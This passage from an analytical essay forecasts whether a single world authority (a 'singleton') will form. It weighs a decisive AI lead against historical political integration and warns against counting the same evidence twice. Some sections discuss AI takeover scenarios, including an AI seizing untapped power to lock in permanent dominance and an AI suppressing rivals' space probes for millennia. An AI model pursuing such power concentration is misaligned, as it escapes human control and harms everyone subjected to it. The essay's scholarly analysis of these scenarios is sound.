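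In each row, the trend adds 0.2 × (1 − L), so it matters most to people who doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead. Completely refuting the trend would lower the forecast by only four points at L = 0.8, but by 14 points at L = 0.3, from above one half to below it.

The formula also shows when Bostrom's "more likely true than not" depends on the trend. The total exceeds one half only if L is greater than 0.375 when q is 0.2, or greater than about 0.17 when q is 0.4. Anyone whose L is between these two values needs the trend, or some other reason for a high q, to agree with him.

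People mostly disagree about L for reasons that don't depend on the history of states or on whether the integration trend is real. For example, Millidge notes that developers have to double training resources for each further equal reduction in a model's errors. He takes this as circumstantial evidence that self-improvement will bring diminishing returns, so a leader would find it hard to pull far ahead. He also notes that adding computing power and electricity takes months or years, however clever the AI is.

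Some scenarios could go under either L or q, but the formula assumes that the two cover separate cases, so a forecaster can count each scenario only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a scenario in which countries or companies at the technological frontier turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing untapped sources of power. Most people would call this a decisive lead if it took a year, but if it took sixty years, it would look more like the gradual rise of an empire.

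### This century and the far future

The trend may lower q for a forecast about this century, because Taagepera's combined curves reach a single polity only around AD 4000. Suppose someone who knows no history gives a singleton a 5 percent chance of forming by 2100 without a decisive lead. Learning about these curves should lower that estimate, perhaps to 2 percent. If L is 0.3, the total probability then falls from 0.335 to 0.314. Almost all of that comes from L, and so from arguments about AI.

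A forecaster can avoid this by arguing that AI will speed the trend up. For the political integration that the curves project by AD 4000 to happen in the 74 years before 2100, it would have to go about 27 times as fast. AI might have such an effect, but the trend is no evidence that it will. Industrialization gives little reason to expect this either, since it sped up economic growth by an even larger factor, but the number of states has risen since 1945.

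People can accept the trend and still be pessimistic, because it could lead to a single authority too late to be useful. In *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, Fabiano and Caleiro describe cooperation growing in scale from single cells to many-celled bodies, and from hunter-gatherers to the European Union. But they doubt that evolution, left to itself, will produce enough global cooperation "in time to prevent severe risks".

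Without a deadline, the trend matters much more, and the jump in q from 0.2 to 0.4 is easier to defend because even the latest of the fitted dates is only a few thousand years away. But L should also be higher over a longer period, because there would be more technologies in which someone could take a decisive lead. Millidge points to space colonization as another chance to do so. An AI that could stop its rivals from launching self-copying probes would end up with nearly everything within reach, even if the rivals survived on Earth. It would have to keep up the ban for thousands, possibly millions, of years before its own colonies were secure. If chances like this raised L from 0.3 to 0.5, the trend would add 10 points to the far-future forecast instead of 14.

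Space settlement could also end the trend. Millidge thinks that warfare over the long distances of space mostly favors the defender, so a power that had settled a distant region could probably hold it. If several independent powers settled distant regions, they would be unlikely to merge later, and q would fall to almost zero. The long-run forecast therefore depends on whether a singleton forms before independent powers spread out.

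Bostrom considers a singleton that forms before space colonization begins. It could give every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws, require them to pass that desire on to their descendants, and delay colonization until it could do this reliably. He admits that this may seem daunting but thinks the problem is basically technical. If he is right, a singleton that formed on Earth could last long after its members were too far apart to police one another. No past empire could instill obedience this way, so how briefly empires lasted would be a poor guide to how long the singleton would last.

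### What remains without AI

We can also test each forecast by keeping the historical trend and removing AI. Jebari and Adler's forecast stays almost the same, though it loses one of the dangers that would give states a reason to cooperate. Forethought's forecast no longer holds, and neither does the argument in Bostrom's fifth chapter. Dai's argument would rest on ordinary economies of scale, which have existed for centuries without producing a single world company. Davidson's leading country would lose the ever faster growth it needs to leave its rivals behind. His argument about space might still hold, but the process would take far longer with human workers and ordinary machines.

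Without AI, the treaties in Bostrom's eleventh chapter would be the kind states have now, with no better inspection and no machines that could commit themselves irreversibly. The prediction of rule by one AI would become a prediction of a world state run by people, perhaps thousands of years from now. Millidge's argument about coalitions would still apply, since states don't need AI to combine against a leader.

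Without minds that copy themselves, Bostrom's 2004 argument would still be valid, but much less urgent. Selection would work at the pace of human generations and take a very long time to remove a love of music or play. A world of ordinary humans would probably have many centuries to notice the problem and set up the singleton he recommends.

Without AI, the argument in the 2006 note would still include the trend, the growing demand for coordination, surveillance, and the possibility of a decisive lead in nanotechnology. For anyone who doesn't expect much from nanotechnology, L would then be close to zero and the total would be nearly the same as q, so the trend would add almost its full 20 points. People who expect little from AI should therefore care far more about whether the trend is real.

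Critics of the singleton hypothesis sometimes leave this version out. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) names two key assumptions behind the hypothesis, the first being that an AGI may be able to modify its own processes and scale itself up as no human can. Rejecting this assumption would lower L a great deal, but Bostrom's hypothesis would still be true if a world republic formed by treaty. The essay also claims more broadly that no single agent or artificial value system could remain stably coherent, even within a limited sphere. If that claim extended to human governments, it would lower q as well, but the essay would then need to explain how some states have kept the same basic constitution for more than two hundred years.

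### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a forecaster starts with q at 0.2 and raises it to 0.4 because of the trend, which multiplies the odds by 8/3, from 1:4 to 2:3. The forecaster then hears that AI will make coordination much easier, and treats this as a separate reason of equal strength. Multiplying the odds by 8/3 again gives 16:9, so q becomes 0.64. With L at 0.3, the total rises from 0.58 to about 0.75.

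Some of this increase is a mistake. The trend is a reason to expect further growth largely because something caused it. If the cause was that each new technology made it easier to organize more people, then anyone who expects the trend to continue already expects new technologies, including AI, to keep doing this. The forecaster has counted AI twice, once separately and once as part of the trend. AI is additional evidence only to the extent that it would make coordination easier than an ordinary new technology would.

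The two reasons fit together better as steps in one argument. AI is a reason to think coordination will become much easier, and history is a reason to think easier coordination leads to larger political units. Suppose the chance of much easier coordination is 0.8 with AI and 0.2 without it. If coordination becomes much easier, the chance of a singleton is 0.5 for someone who relies on the trend and 0.25 for someone who doesn't. Otherwise, it is 0.1 for both. With AI and the trend, q is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The same calculation gives the other three values.

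| Value of q | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using the trend | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Ignoring the trend | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Deleting the trend lowers q by 20 points, and deleting AI lowers it by 24. These add up to 44 points, but q was only 42 to begin with, and deleting both lowers it by 29. The two results therefore can't be added to work out how much of a forecast comes from history and how much from AI. In this example, the trend adds 20 points in a world with AI but only 5 without it, because without AI the trend has much less easy coordination to build on.

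AI therefore makes the trend matter in fewer cases, because it raises L, but matter more in those cases, because it makes easy coordination more likely.

All this assumes that past units grew because coordination became easier. If conquest was the main cause, as Carneiro thought, then history is much weaker evidence for what AI will do inside an organization, and the 0.5 in the example should move toward 0.25. A forecaster can't count the whole trend as evidence for the effect of easier coordination and again as evidence for the effect of war, but can add reasons that have separate causes. For example, if people struggle for recognition until a common authority guarantees it, as Wendt argues, that would raise q whether or not AI made anything easier to run.

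Dai's argument overlaps with the decisive lead in a similar way. A country that put its whole economy under one AGI would pull far ahead only if its AI was much better or if other countries were slow to copy it. Such a country may already have a decisive lead, so a forecaster who has counted this case in L should not count it again in q as a benefit of easier coordination.
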